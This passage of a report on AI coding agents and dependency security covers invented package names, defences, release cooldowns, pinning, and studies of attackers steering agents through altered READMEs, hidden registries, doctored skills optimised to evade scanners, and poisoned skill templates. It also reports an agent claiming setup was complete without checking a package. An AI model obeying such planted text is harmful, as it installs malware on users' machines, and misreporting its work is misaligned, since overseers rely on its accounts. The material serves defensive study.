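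Churilov also found at least 23 names suggested by the models that had previously hosted malware. He calls them natural targets, but npm has replaced the malware under 13 of the names with its own placeholders, so nobody else can publish under those names while npm keeps the placeholders. The other ten were on PyPI, which has removed the packages, and it is unclear whether outsiders can register those names again. The past malware also doesn't prove slopsquatting, since people who register look-alike packages choose plausible names too.

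### From a model's answer to an agent's installation

The models in these studies answered from memory, and Churilov excludes agents from his conclusions. An agent can search the registry before it writes any code, and if it tries to install a missing package, it gets an error and can choose another one. A model's 4 per cent rate therefore doesn't mean that 4 per cent of an agent's installations go wrong.

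In spring 2025, Park compared models without tools to coding agents. He first gave eleven models 100 web-development tasks without tools, then manually ran the ten tasks that had produced the most invented package names in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex CLI invented about half as many names as the models without tools. Cursor, which he had connected to MCP servers for current documentation and web search, invented even fewer, but still did so occasionally.

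The comparison may make the agents look better than they are. Park selected the ten tasks because the models had done badly on them, and bad results that are partly due to chance tend to improve on a second attempt. The tasks also required the latest libraries in unusual combinations, so they are a poor guide to ordinary work. One of the names he presents as invented is actually the import name of a real monitoring library, the same mix-up that Churilov had to correct.

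Park's most useful example is a single session in which OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a web application that crashed when he started it, then advised him to fix the crash by installing a package that didn't exist. An agent that repairs its own errors would have run the install command itself.

Agents also don't always make checks that would be easy. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., 2026) reports that when users asked coding assistants to copy a code repository by name, the assistants fetched a wrong, invented address in 7 to 20 of 20 runs. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) found that invented package names can lead to real installations in Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands, though the instructions were written to provoke such installations. None of these studies measured how often current agents install invented packages in everyday use.

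### Why looking the name up isn't enough

Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't protect an agent once an attacker has registered an invented name, because the lookup finds the attacker's package and the agent installs it. The check rejects only invented names that nobody has registered, and installing those would have failed anyway. Spracklen and colleagues dismissed simple filtering against a registry list for this reason, and YUL's block on missing packages has the same limit.

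A lookup can check more than whether a package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a system for models that run on a user's own computer. It extracts package names from the model's code and passes them to a classifier that examines the packages' metadata. If the classifier flags a name, the system reruns the model at a higher temperature, which makes its output more random, and eventually switches to another model. The added randomness may stop a model from repeating the same invented name. But Spracklen and colleagues found that models also invent more names at higher temperatures. For OpenAI's models, the increase was sharp above 1, and the system goes up to 1.2.

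Metadata can't always distinguish a genuine package from a malicious one. Both have few downloads and no history when they are newly published, and an attacker can register a name early and wait until it no longer looks new.

### The react-codeshift case

In the best-documented case outside a laboratory, which involved no attacker, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered the npm name `react-codeshift` on 14 January 2026. Nobody had published a package under that name before. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to run it.

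Eriksen traced the name `react-codeshift` to a commit of 17 October 2025 that added 47 skills to a public collection. A language model had written them, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills contained commands starting with `npx react-codeshift`. The npx tool downloads a package if necessary and runs it, so a single command would have been enough for an attack. Eriksen thinks the model merged the names of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

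Other people then copied the collection. About 100 copies kept the file in its original place, one user put it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project.

Eriksen's package was empty. npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to mirrors and security scanners, and then one to four a day for the five days he shows. He thinks the later downloads came from agents following the skill, because downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero. This is plausible, but download counts don't identify who made the request, so the downloads could also have come from people copying the command.

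The case differs from the attack that Spracklen and Churilov studied because a model had to invent the name only once. Every later agent followed a written instruction, so a model that never invents packages would have been just as exposed. People make this mistake too. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes how a database library's official documentation included an instruction to run a command whose package didn't exist.

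### Which defences reduce the problem

Developers can try to stop a model from inventing package names or block the installation of packages with those names. Researchers have tested the first approach more thoroughly, mostly on small open models. Retrieval searches a database of real packages and adds the closest matches to the prompt. In self-refinement, the model checks its own answer. Fine-tuning trains the model further on answers that contain only real packages.

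Djire and colleagues compared seven defences against invented package names that need no retraining, testing them on eight models and four languages. Retrieval gave the lowest rate of invented names in 19 of the 32 combinations, though their abstract says 18. It cut the rate by 23 to 25 percentage points for Ruby and Rust and by 11 for Python. For JavaScript, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average across all eight rose by 12.7 points. They suspect the npm index or the search settings caused the increase. Because the results vary by language, anyone who adopts retrieval should test it on each language separately.

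Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, lowered the average rate of invented package names from 29.7 to 25.6 per cent without any database. A model can also avoid inventing names by recommending almost nothing, so Djire and colleagues measured whether the suggested packages suited the task. Greedy decoding best balanced avoiding invented names with suggesting suitable packages. All the defences weakened when a prompt already contained invented names. Rates rose by up to 45 percentage points and reached 81 to 95 per cent for Ruby. Retrieval and self-refinement held up better than changes to decoding alone.

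Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, change the model itself with a method they call adaptive unlearning. The model answers a set of prompts, and a program checks each package name against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L = 1.00 · L(real names) + 1.25 · L(invented names) + 1.00 · L(all other text)

The first term makes real names more likely, the second makes invented names less likely than before training, and the third keeps the rest of the model's output close to what it was. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues. Without the rewording, the rate stayed above 10 per cent.

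| Defence | Source | Models | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | *We Have a Package for You!* | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 12.2% | A database to maintain |
| Fine-tuning | *We Have a Package for You!* | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 2.7% | Coding score fell from 51.4 to 25.3 |
| Retrieval | Djire and colleagues | Average of eight small models | 29.7% | 18.1% | Worse for JavaScript |
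| Greedy decoding | Djire and colleagues | Average of eight small models | 29.7% | 25.6% | Less varied output |
| Adaptive unlearning | *LLM Ghostbusters* | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | Coding score rose from 67.0 to 68.6 |
| Adaptive unlearning | *LLM Ghostbusters* | DeepSeek-Coder 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | Coding score fell from 77.4 to 73.2 |

The studies used different prompts, so the percentages are comparable only within a study. Adaptive unlearning looks strongest, but its test was narrow. Training used 20 prompts chosen because they produced many invented names, and the 40 test prompts were two rewordings of each. The effect therefore held for reworded prompts, but the test didn't show whether it extends to new programming tasks. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented package names by monitoring the model's output as it generates each one.

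Adaptive unlearning is also vulnerable to what its developers call oracle poisoning, where the oracle is the list used to decide which names are real. If an attacker registers an invented name before training, the list includes it, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. Nothing in the process would reveal the error. Churilov's figures suggest that this would rarely happen by chance, but an attacker could choose names to poison the list. *LLM Ghostbusters* therefore calls for a registry copy audited for such registrations, which again means curating packages. Retrieval depends on its database in the same way. The 2024 study limited that risk by using only the 20,000 most popular Python packages.

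A curated catalogue with no public fallback also blocks packages that an attacker has already registered under invented names. Spracklen and colleagues accept that a list of known good packages works better than only checking whether a package exists, but they call it blunt and say it needs constant updating.

Registries could also refuse the names that models invent most often. PyPI already prohibits some names and treats certain spellings as equivalent. Its security team reviewed the more than 100 Python names on Churilov's earlier list and found that outsiders could register only 41. Blocking those 41 would take little work and would protect every PyPI user, whichever model or agent they use. But it wouldn't help with the many names that only one model invents, and PyPI would need a new list for each new generation of models.

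## Which version should an agent install?

After an agent has chosen a genuine package, it still has to pick a release. An old release may contain flaws that attackers already know about, and a new one may contain malware that nobody has found yet.

### Do agents choose worse than people?

Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, compared agents with people on the 117,062 dependency changes mentioned in the opening section. For each pull request, they reconstructed the manifest before and after the change. They then looked up every version that the author had added or updated to, and counted only flaws that already had a public advisory. They published these results in January 2026:

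| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Versions added or updated to | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a patched version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Share of those that need a new major version | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable dependencies removed or replaced | 826 | 1,975 |
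| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | -98 | +1,316 |

The agents chose a known-vulnerable version one and a half times as often as people did, but the gap is less than one percentage point. The agents' choices introduced slightly fewer critical vulnerabilities than people's did (290 versus 305), from a similar number of versions, so the extra flaws the agents introduced were less severe.

More than a third of the vulnerable versions the agents chose could be fixed only by moving to a new major version, which may break existing code. This suggests that the agents often picked old major versions, as they would if they relied on memory, but Singla and colleagues didn't examine how the agents chose versions.

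The two groups probably worked on different tasks. People's pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, while agents' averaged fewer than two. A developer who replaces old packages will remove many vulnerable ones, while an agent that adds a login page may remove none. The net effect therefore depends heavily on who did the maintenance work. Singla and colleagues use the human figures only as context. The rate at which each group chose vulnerable versions is a fairer comparison, but an agent working in an old project may have to choose old versions for compatibility.

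The agents are dated too, since the pull requests come from a dataset published in 2025 and cover Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as they were then. The newer agents in the YUL experiments still declared stale versions in 29 and 39 per cent of runs, but stale versions aren't necessarily vulnerable. A fair comparison would give people and current agents the same tasks. Singla and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, DepDec-Bench, an agent benchmark whose tasks include reusing a package the project already has and avoiding needless additions.

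### The claim that one version in five is safe

A much more alarming figure comes from Endor Labs, a company that sells dependency security tools. Plate and Compagna (2025) report in *State of Dependency Management 2025* that only one in five dependency versions recommended by AI coding assistants is safe to use. By their count, 49 per cent have known vulnerabilities and 34 per cent don't exist in the registry.

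Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* defines "safe" as neither invented nor vulnerable, and puts the vulnerable share at 44 to 49 per cent, depending on the model. Subtracting both groups leaves 17 to 22 per cent, so the headline matches the definition. But the definition combines two very different problems. A version that nobody has published fails to install, and the agent has to try again, whereas a vulnerable version installs without warning.

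Endor's figures imply that about three-quarters of the versions that do exist are vulnerable, some 30 times the rate that Singla and colleagues found. Endor tested recommendations, while Singla and colleagues examined changes that agents had submitted to popular repositories. That difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because a vulnerable version usually passes the project's tests. The choice of packages and prompts may matter more, but Endor's summary describes neither. Endor's figure therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often agents install vulnerable versions in ordinary work.

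Endor also reports that dependency safety improved threefold when agents had tools. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* reports that a small model with live package data left 19 fewer critical and 38 fewer high-severity vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. Both companies sell such data, but the YUL experiments point the same way. Looking versions up is plainly better than recalling them, but the agent still has to choose which of the listed releases to install.

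### The case for the latest release

Sharma and colleagues, who built YUL, want the agent to use the latest release because it contains every fix published so far. They cite a 2015 study by Cox and colleagues, which found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones. That is a correlation, and teams that neglect updates may neglect other precautions too. Sharma and colleagues also cite David A. Wheeler, who argued in August 2026 that the volume of new vulnerabilities requires deploying updates faster.

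That volume has grown quickly. The Stack's *Patch Tuesday* reports that Microsoft released a record 620 patches in July 2026 and another 421 in August. It links the July record to a new AI model that finds unknown flaws. These patches were for Microsoft's own products, but AI models can search open-source packages for flaws in the same way.

Attackers may also have become faster at exploiting flaws once a fix is public. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, reports that he shared a patch for discussion and saw attempts to exploit the flaw on his website within about ten minutes (linked in Willison, 2026). He writes that releasing a fix within a week or two is normally reasonable. One maintainer's experience doesn't establish how often attackers react so quickly, but it weakens the assumption that a service can safely run an old version for a week.

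### The case for waiting

Waiting before installing a new release helps protect an agent from malicious releases. In September 2025, an attacker phished an npm maintainer's credentials and published malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says the malicious versions were available for roughly two hours. An agent that installed the newest release of one of these packages during that time would have received the malware. Refusing releases less than a day old would have prevented this.

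GitHub bases Dependabot's default three-day cooldown partly on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. GitHub says a cooldown could have kept out most of the short-lived malicious releases in those incidents. In a separate replay of recorded attacks, described in a later section, waiting one day keeps out 36 of 41 malicious releases.

Malware seems to be detected faster in popular packages. GitHub's claim concerns those packages, which many people and scanners check. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Ohm and colleagues in which malicious packages took an average of 209 days to be reported and removed. A three-day wait would do little against malware that stays in an obscure package for months. Reviews of known incidents also leave out malicious releases that nobody has found.

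Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reports that half of the organisations it studied use third-party libraries within a day of their release.

### How a cooldown works

With a cooldown, the installer or update tool ignores releases younger than a set age. The idea is older than the recent attacks. Renovate, an update tool similar to Dependabot, introduced a waiting period in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, and a withdrawal could break projects that had already updated.

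Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, list npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv among the package managers that now have a cooldown setting. Dependabot has offered one since July 2025. A Python project could configure it like this:

```yaml
version: 2
updates:
  - package-ecosystem: "pip"
    directory: "/"
    schedule:
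      interval: "daily"
    cooldown:
      default-days: 7
      semver-major-days: 30
      exclude: ["cryptography"]
```

Dependabot then waits a week before proposing an ordinary release and 30 days before proposing a new major version, but it proposes new releases of the encryption library `cryptography` immediately. Security updates also remain exempt from these waits (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

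This configuration doesn't restrict an agent that runs an install command itself, because the command bypasses Dependabot. A company must also set a cooldown where the agent can't change it, in the package manager or in a proxy such as Aikido's Safe Chain.

Few projects had a cooldown before GitHub introduced the default. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 adopted one between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the 92 adoptions with a known motive, 83 involved security, and 43 of those followed a warning from an automated code checker. Among projects that set a general delay, 64 per cent chose seven days. Tanaka and colleagues stress that this popularity doesn't make seven days, or GitHub's default of three, the best choice.

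No repository in the study permanently removed its cooldown. Some maintainers removed the setting temporarily because Dependabot, which didn't yet support it for container images, stopped running. Another project wrote `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4` and got no delay. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so it is worth checking that the tool holds back a new release.

### Who examines the release in the meantime?

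The security company Pixee objects that a waiting period achieves nothing if nobody uses it to look at the code. Its *The Week the Defenders Bet on Time* says that most teams merge the release on day four exactly as they would have on day one, without looking at the code.

That is probably true of most teams, but a team can benefit from a cooldown without examining anything, as long as somebody else does. Security companies scan new releases automatically and can find suspicious code before it harms anyone. Other malware may be discovered only after it damages somebody's system. If everyone waited three days, the cooldown would only postpone that damage to day four. Today many people install new releases right away, but relying on them means letting them take the risk.

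A small number of maintainers could take on the work for everyone else. He et al. simulated attacks on the 1,000 most influential npm packages, assuming that the maintainers of 100 selected packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update. The average reach of an attack fell by 30 per cent. It fell by 76 per cent if these maintainers could also pin transitive dependencies for everyone who used their packages, which npm doesn't allow. Both results are upper limits because they assume that reviewers recognise all malware and approve every good update without delay.

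Attackers can also adapt by publishing code that stays inactive until the cooldown ends. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

### A release that is two hours old

Suppose the agent from the opening session needs a web framework. Version 4.2.0 is 40 days old, and the publisher released 4.2.1 two hours ago. The company uses YUL and a three-day cooldown.

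The agent writes an exact requirement for 4.2.0. YUL blocks it as stale and suggests 4.2.1. When the agent requests 4.2.1, the package manager refuses to install it because the release is only two hours old. Until 4.2.1 is three days old, no exact version satisfies both rules, and the agent may try to switch one of them off.

A version range solves the immediate problem. If the agent writes `>=4.2.0`, YUL counts the declaration as up to date because the range includes 4.2.1, even though the cooldown makes the package manager install the older 4.2.0. This doesn't work for GitHub Actions, where YUL suggests the exact commit of the latest release.

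Which rule serves the company better depends on what the new release contains:

| What 4.2.1 contains | Latest release only | Strict three-day cooldown | Cooldown with an exception for published vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | Installs 4.2.1 | Installs 4.2.0 | Installs 4.2.0 |
| A fix for a published vulnerability | Installs the fix | Keeps the flaw for up to three days | Installs the fix |
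| A fix for a flaw with no advisory yet | Installs the fix | Keeps the flaw for up to three days | Keeps the flaw for up to three days |
| Malware that somebody finds within hours | Installs the malware | Installs 4.2.0 | Installs 4.2.0 |
| Malware that stays hidden for weeks | Installs the malware | Installs the malware three days later | Installs the malware three days later |

GitHub's exception for security fixes settles much of the dispute, since Wheeler's argument is about getting those fixes quickly. The dispute remains for flaws without a published advisory, because the exception depends on one. Madhavapeddy saw attackers react to a patch while developers were still discussing it.

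The agent also shouldn't decide for itself that a release is urgent. An attacker can write "critical security fix" in the release notes of a malicious version, and an agent that believes the notes will skip the wait. The exception needs to be based on an advisory from a source the package's publisher doesn't control.

### When waiting lowers the risk

A simple inequality expresses the trade-off. Waiting *d* days before installing a new release lowers the expected harm if

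p · f(d) · M > q · e(d) · V

- **p** is the probability that the release is malicious.
- **f(d)** is the probability that somebody finds and removes a malicious release within *d* days.
- **M** is the harm from installing it.
- **q** is the probability that the release fixes a serious flaw in the version the project would otherwise use, and that no exception lets the fix through.
- **e(d)** is the probability that an attacker exploits that flaw in this particular project within *d* days.
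- **V** is the harm from that attack.

The left side of the inequality is the harm that waiting prevents, and the right side is the harm it allows. The inequality assumes that the older version contains no malware, that other people's cooldowns don't slow detection, and that going a few days without new features does no harm.

Nobody has measured all six quantities, so these numbers are invented. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, a three-day wait catches 90 per cent of those, and both kinds of attack do equal harm. The left side is then 0.00009 times the harm. If one release in 100 fixes a serious flaw without an advisory, waiting is safer as long as the chance of an attack on the project within those three days is below 0.9 per cent. The chance could be higher than that for a public website whose flaw attackers probe within minutes, but it probably wouldn't be for an internal tool.

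The values also change during a project. While an agent is still building a service, outsiders usually can't reach it, so *e* is close to zero. But malware can run as soon as the agent installs it. Waiting therefore makes most sense during development, and quick patching matters more once the service is public.

If people find most malware in popular packages within hours, *f* rises steeply at first and then levels off, while the risk from an unpatched flaw keeps growing, so the first day of waiting is more useful than the seventh. For an obscure package, more than a week may pass before anyone examines the code.

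An agent doesn't have to estimate these probabilities. A hook or proxy could apply a fixed rule:

1. Discard releases that are younger than the cooldown or have a known vulnerability that matters to the project, and take the newest compatible release that remains.
2. If none remains, allow a younger release that an independent advisory lists as the fix.
3. If there is no such release, stop and ask a person.

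Sharma and colleagues report that Bagmar and Saraf's hook allows an older version if it has no known vulnerability. They count this as a weakness, but a cooldown requires it. YUL could enforce the first step if it compared each declaration with the newest release past the cooldown instead of the newest overall. Its developers acknowledge that cooldowns prolong the use of stale versions, but they tested only the latest-release rule.

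### Pinning

Pinning means declaring one exact version of a dependency instead of a range. This stops a new release from entering the project automatically, whether it contains malware or a fix. Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye note in *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) that pinning makes builds reproducible but leaves the developer responsible for every update. Sharma and colleagues cite studies that document how pinned dependencies go out of date, including Rahman and colleagues' 2025 comparison of pinning and ranges in npm, PyPI and Cargo.

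He and colleagues tested whether pinning at least keeps out malicious updates. For 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, they reconstructed which versions npm would have installed at five points over a year, then repeated this with every direct dependency pinned. With pinning, the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70, and the average number of outdated direct dependencies rose from 5.96 to 8.78. The number of dependencies that could still update automatically barely fell, from 432 to 428.

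Pinning achieved so little because a project can pin only the packages it names itself, and most of the packages it installs are pulled in by other packages. In large projects, pinning increased the risk of compromise. Suppose a project accepts any 2.x release of a date library, and one of its other packages needs at least version 2.4. npm can install a single copy, say 2.6, for both. If the project pins 2.1, npm has to install 2.1 for the project and 2.6 for the other package. The two copies may have different dependencies, and an attacker could compromise any of them.

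He and colleagues estimated the effect of pinning with a regression, where *n* is the total number of dependencies:

change in ln(automatically updating dependencies + 1) = -0.519 + 0.084 · ln(n)

In a project with 50 dependencies, pinning reduces the number that update automatically by about 17 per cent. The reduction disappears at 498 dependencies, and beyond that pinning increases the number. About a quarter of the GitHub projects in the sample were that large.

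The simulation assumed that nobody updated a pinned version for a year, which exaggerates the downside of pinning for teams that use Dependabot. It also counted opportunities for an attack, not actual attacks. The increase for large projects is specific to npm, because most other package managers allow only one version of each package.

He and colleagues recommend that applications commit a lockfile, which also pins the versions of transitive dependencies. Only 44 per cent of the GitHub projects in their sample did so. A lockfile protects a project until somebody generates a new one. An agent that deletes the lockfile to resolve a version conflict makes npm choose every version again and may install dozens of new releases at once. A cooldown set in npm would exclude the newest of them.

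### Adding no package

The agent can also avoid choosing a version by not adding a package, and the project then also avoids that package's transitive dependencies and future updates. In Singla and colleagues' data, additions made up 45 per cent of the agents' dependency changes, compared with 29.5 per cent for removals.

Agents already do without a package in some settings. In the YUL experiments without the hook, Claude Opus 5.5 declared no package in 34 of 180 runs, including 21 of the 30 npm runs. The npm tasks came from the most-downloaded npm packages, some of which are presumably simple enough for an agent to replace with a few lines of code.

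Code that the agent writes itself has its own risks. If the agent makes a mistake in a function that unpacks uploaded files, nobody will publish an advisory, no scanner will match the function to a known vulnerability, and no outside maintainer will send a fix. The team has to find and repair the flaw itself. Singla and colleagues cite large evaluations in which a substantial share of AI-generated code had detectable security weaknesses.

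The paper's method can't detect this problem. If an agent replaces a vulnerable package with equally vulnerable code of its own, the manifest has one fewer known vulnerability, and the change counts as a fix. A company that judges its agents by the number of known vulnerabilities would reward them for writing their own code instead of installing packages.

The language's standard library, or a package the project already uses, often avoids both problems. Otherwise, whether the agent should write the code or install a new package depends on how hard the code is to get right. If the agent only needs to pad a string to a fixed length, a developer can check the few lines it writes faster than the history of a new package. For encryption, logins or files uploaded by strangers, ordinary tests may miss dangerous mistakes. A widely used package is usually safer in these cases because outsiders search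 it for flaws and its maintainers publish fixes.

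## Can attackers steer agents through instructions, skills and tools?

A rule about versions doesn't protect an agent that installs the wrong package. Outsiders write much of the text that agents follow when choosing what to install, including project documentation and skills shared in marketplaces. An attacker who changes this text doesn't have to break into a registry or steal a maintainer's password. Researchers have planted such text and counted how often agents followed it. Attackers have also targeted coding agents in real attacks, but those cases rarely show what an agent read or why it acted.

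### Altered setup instructions

Bagmar and Saraf built ordinary-looking Python projects, each with a trap in the text or settings that an agent reads during setup. They told each agent to read the project files, install all dependencies and import the main module. For most traps, they ran each combination of harness and model ten times. For misspelled package names and vulnerable versions, they tested ten packages three times each. A run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided or reported the trap before installing the package.

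The table shows how often six of the nine combinations caught nine of the traps:

| Trap | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | Cursor, automatic model choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | 30/30 | 29/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| Real name with the hyphen or dot changed | 30/30 | 19/30 | 30/30 | 25/30 | 29/30 | 2/30 |
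| "Internal" registry that also serves a poisoned common package | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 |
| Untrusted registry on the same machine | 10/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Untrusted registry at a web address | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Extra registry hidden in the requirements file | 10/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Build file that changes pip's settings | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
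| Version with a known vulnerability | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Error message that recommends a package | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

Bagmar and Saraf suspect that the agents spotted bad package names better than bad sources because models were trained on many security advisories about misspelled packages, whereas the pip option that adds a second registry is routine. They found that option in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub, a rough count that includes copied projects. An agent that refused every extra registry would therefore fail on many legitimate projects.

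The "internal" registry trap exploits this habit. The README gives a plausible reason to add the registry, which is that it hosts a private package found nowhere else. But the registry also offers a suspiciously high version of a common testing tool, and pip picks the higher version. Models that split the installation into several commands did so to avoid version conflicts, so not every catch in this row means the model was suspicious.

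When Claude Code with Opus refused the registry on the same machine, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected secrets. In one of its failed runs, Sonnet reported that setup was complete without ever opening the package. Inspecting a package helps if the malicious code is readable, as it was here, but an attacker could hide it better.

Opus caught this trap less often in Copilot CLI than in Claude Code. Sonnet, however, caught the registry at a web address in all ten Copilot runs and none of the ten Claude Code runs. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the Opus result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the Sonnet result to Copilot's security-minded built-in instructions. They may be right, but the two harnesses differ in many other ways, so swapping one for the other can't isolate the effect of a single feature.

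### Warnings that come too late

None of the nine combinations of model and agent refused to install a vulnerable version in any of 270 runs. Opus named the vulnerability after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with Copilot CLI. The other seven combinations never mentioned it. A warning after installation still has some value, because a vulnerable package does no harm until somebody exploits it and the developer can upgrade before release, whereas malware may already have done its damage by then.

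The models could recite these vulnerabilities when asked directly. In a separate test, an instruction to check every version against known vulnerabilities raised Sonnet's catches from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. Even the most specific advice about names and sources had no effect on how often vulnerable versions were caught.

That advice did help Codex's three models, which found the hidden registry in 93 per cent of runs, up from none of 15. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the same models had caught this trap in 9 of 30 runs of the main experiment without any advice. A developer who relies on written instructions also has to foresee and mention each kind of attack.

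Whether an agent warns about a vulnerable package can also depend on what the package manager prints. Bagmar and Saraf asked Opus and GPT-5.5 to install 20 known-vulnerable package versions in each of three languages. Pip and Cargo print no security warning, and neither model gave one when using them. After installation, npm prints a warning, which Opus passed on all 20 times and GPT-5.5 only once.

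Asking for a security review after installation worked better. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it every time the user casually asked for a review. The model could recognise the attack but didn't look for it during setup, which is a good reason to have the harness force the check before installation.

### A hook that caught ten of eleven traps

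Bagmar and Saraf wrote a check for Claude Code, in about 400 lines of Python, that blocks any pip install command that fails one of seven tests. The tests compare the package's name with those of known packages, confirm that the package exists, check its age and source, look for registries hidden in requirements files or pip settings, and search a vulnerability database.

The hook caught ten of the eleven traps it was tested on, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. It missed the trap in which an error message recommended a package, because that package exists on PyPI and looks legitimate. The agents caught that trap every time by noticing that the recommendation came from an odd place. The hook's name and source tests raised five false alarms on the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages.

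The hook's developers built it for these traps, so its score of ten out of eleven isn't an estimate of how well it would do against new attacks. The developers list commands it doesn't cover, such as those that install everything from a lockfile without naming a package. Sharma and colleagues add that it ignores versions an agent types straight into a file, such as a GitHub Actions workflow.

Bagmar and Saraf fixed the traps in advance and didn't rewrite them to get around the hook. Most traps appeared in only one project, so different wording might have changed the results. The tests covered projects that a developer has just copied. They didn't separately cover a README altered through a pull request to a popular project, which would probably reach more people.

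### Skills that recommend a package

A skill can influence every later task for which the agent loads it, whereas a README affects one project. In Claude Code, the model chooses a skill from a short description and only then reads its full instructions, according to *One Skill Too Many* (2026).

In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a doctored skill could make a model recommend a particular package. Their attacker can edit the skill and register the package, but can't change the model or the user's request. They gave five open models Python questions from the benchmark that Spracklen and colleagues built to study invented package names. They measured the share of answers that imported the attacker's package, declared it or told the user to install it.

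They compared a skill that openly recommended the package with one that they had optimised. To produce the optimised skill, a language model wrote additions in the style of a company security policy and a second program scored the results. The system saved successful approaches and reused them in later attempts. The ranges below cover four sets of questions:

| Model | Open recommendation | Optimised skill |
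|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5–12.9% | 39.4–78.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.0–19.4% | 21.4–36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15.4–66.7% | 31.8–89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 9.5–62.9% | 52.2–94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 16.7–87.5% | 62.1–100% |

The largest model was the easiest to steer, perhaps because it follows instructions more faithfully. Using a bigger model is therefore no obvious defence.

Liu and colleagues present the attack as stealthy, but these rates come from a version that made no attempt at stealth. Their scoring formula is a weighted average:

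score = (α · inclusion + 10β · stealth + 10γ · fluency) / (α + β + γ)

Inclusion measures how fully the answer adopts the package, on a scale from 1 to 10. Stealth and fluency range from 0 to 1. For the main results, Liu and colleagues set α, the weight on inclusion, to 1 and the other two weights to 0, so only inclusion counted. They also turned off a rule that penalises skills for naming the package in plain text.

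Removing the package name from the skill, or obscuring it heavily, reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Reviewers can therefore look for any package that a skill mentions without good reason. A plain text search isn't enough, because lightly disguised names still worked.

Most automated scanners missed the doctored skills. Three tools that analyse a skill's text without running it failed to identify them as malicious, though one rated them low risk. One of four tools that use machine learning or language models detected them, as did a commercial sandbox that runs the skill and monitors its behaviour. Liu and colleagues then rewrote a skill using feedback from the two successful tools. The sandbox lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious, and the other tool no longer flagged the skill. The researchers count both results as evasion, although a "suspicious" verdict would still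 alert a careful user. The rewrite also reduced the skill's success rate from 89.7 to 65.5 per cent.

The study measured which packages the models recommended, not whether they were installed. The models were small by current standards, and the study didn't test any commercial coding agents. Some of the test sets were also small. For example, a rate of 93.55 per cent corresponds to 29 of 31 questions. The results show that a skill can strongly influence which package a model suggests, but not how often a current agent would install it.

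### Skills that contain malicious code

Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested working agents by putting harmful code into the examples and configuration templates that skills offer as models to copy. A skill for processing documents might include a sample function that also sends stored passwords to an outsider. The skill never tells the agent to steal anything, but the agent copies the example because it looks like the recommended way to do the job.

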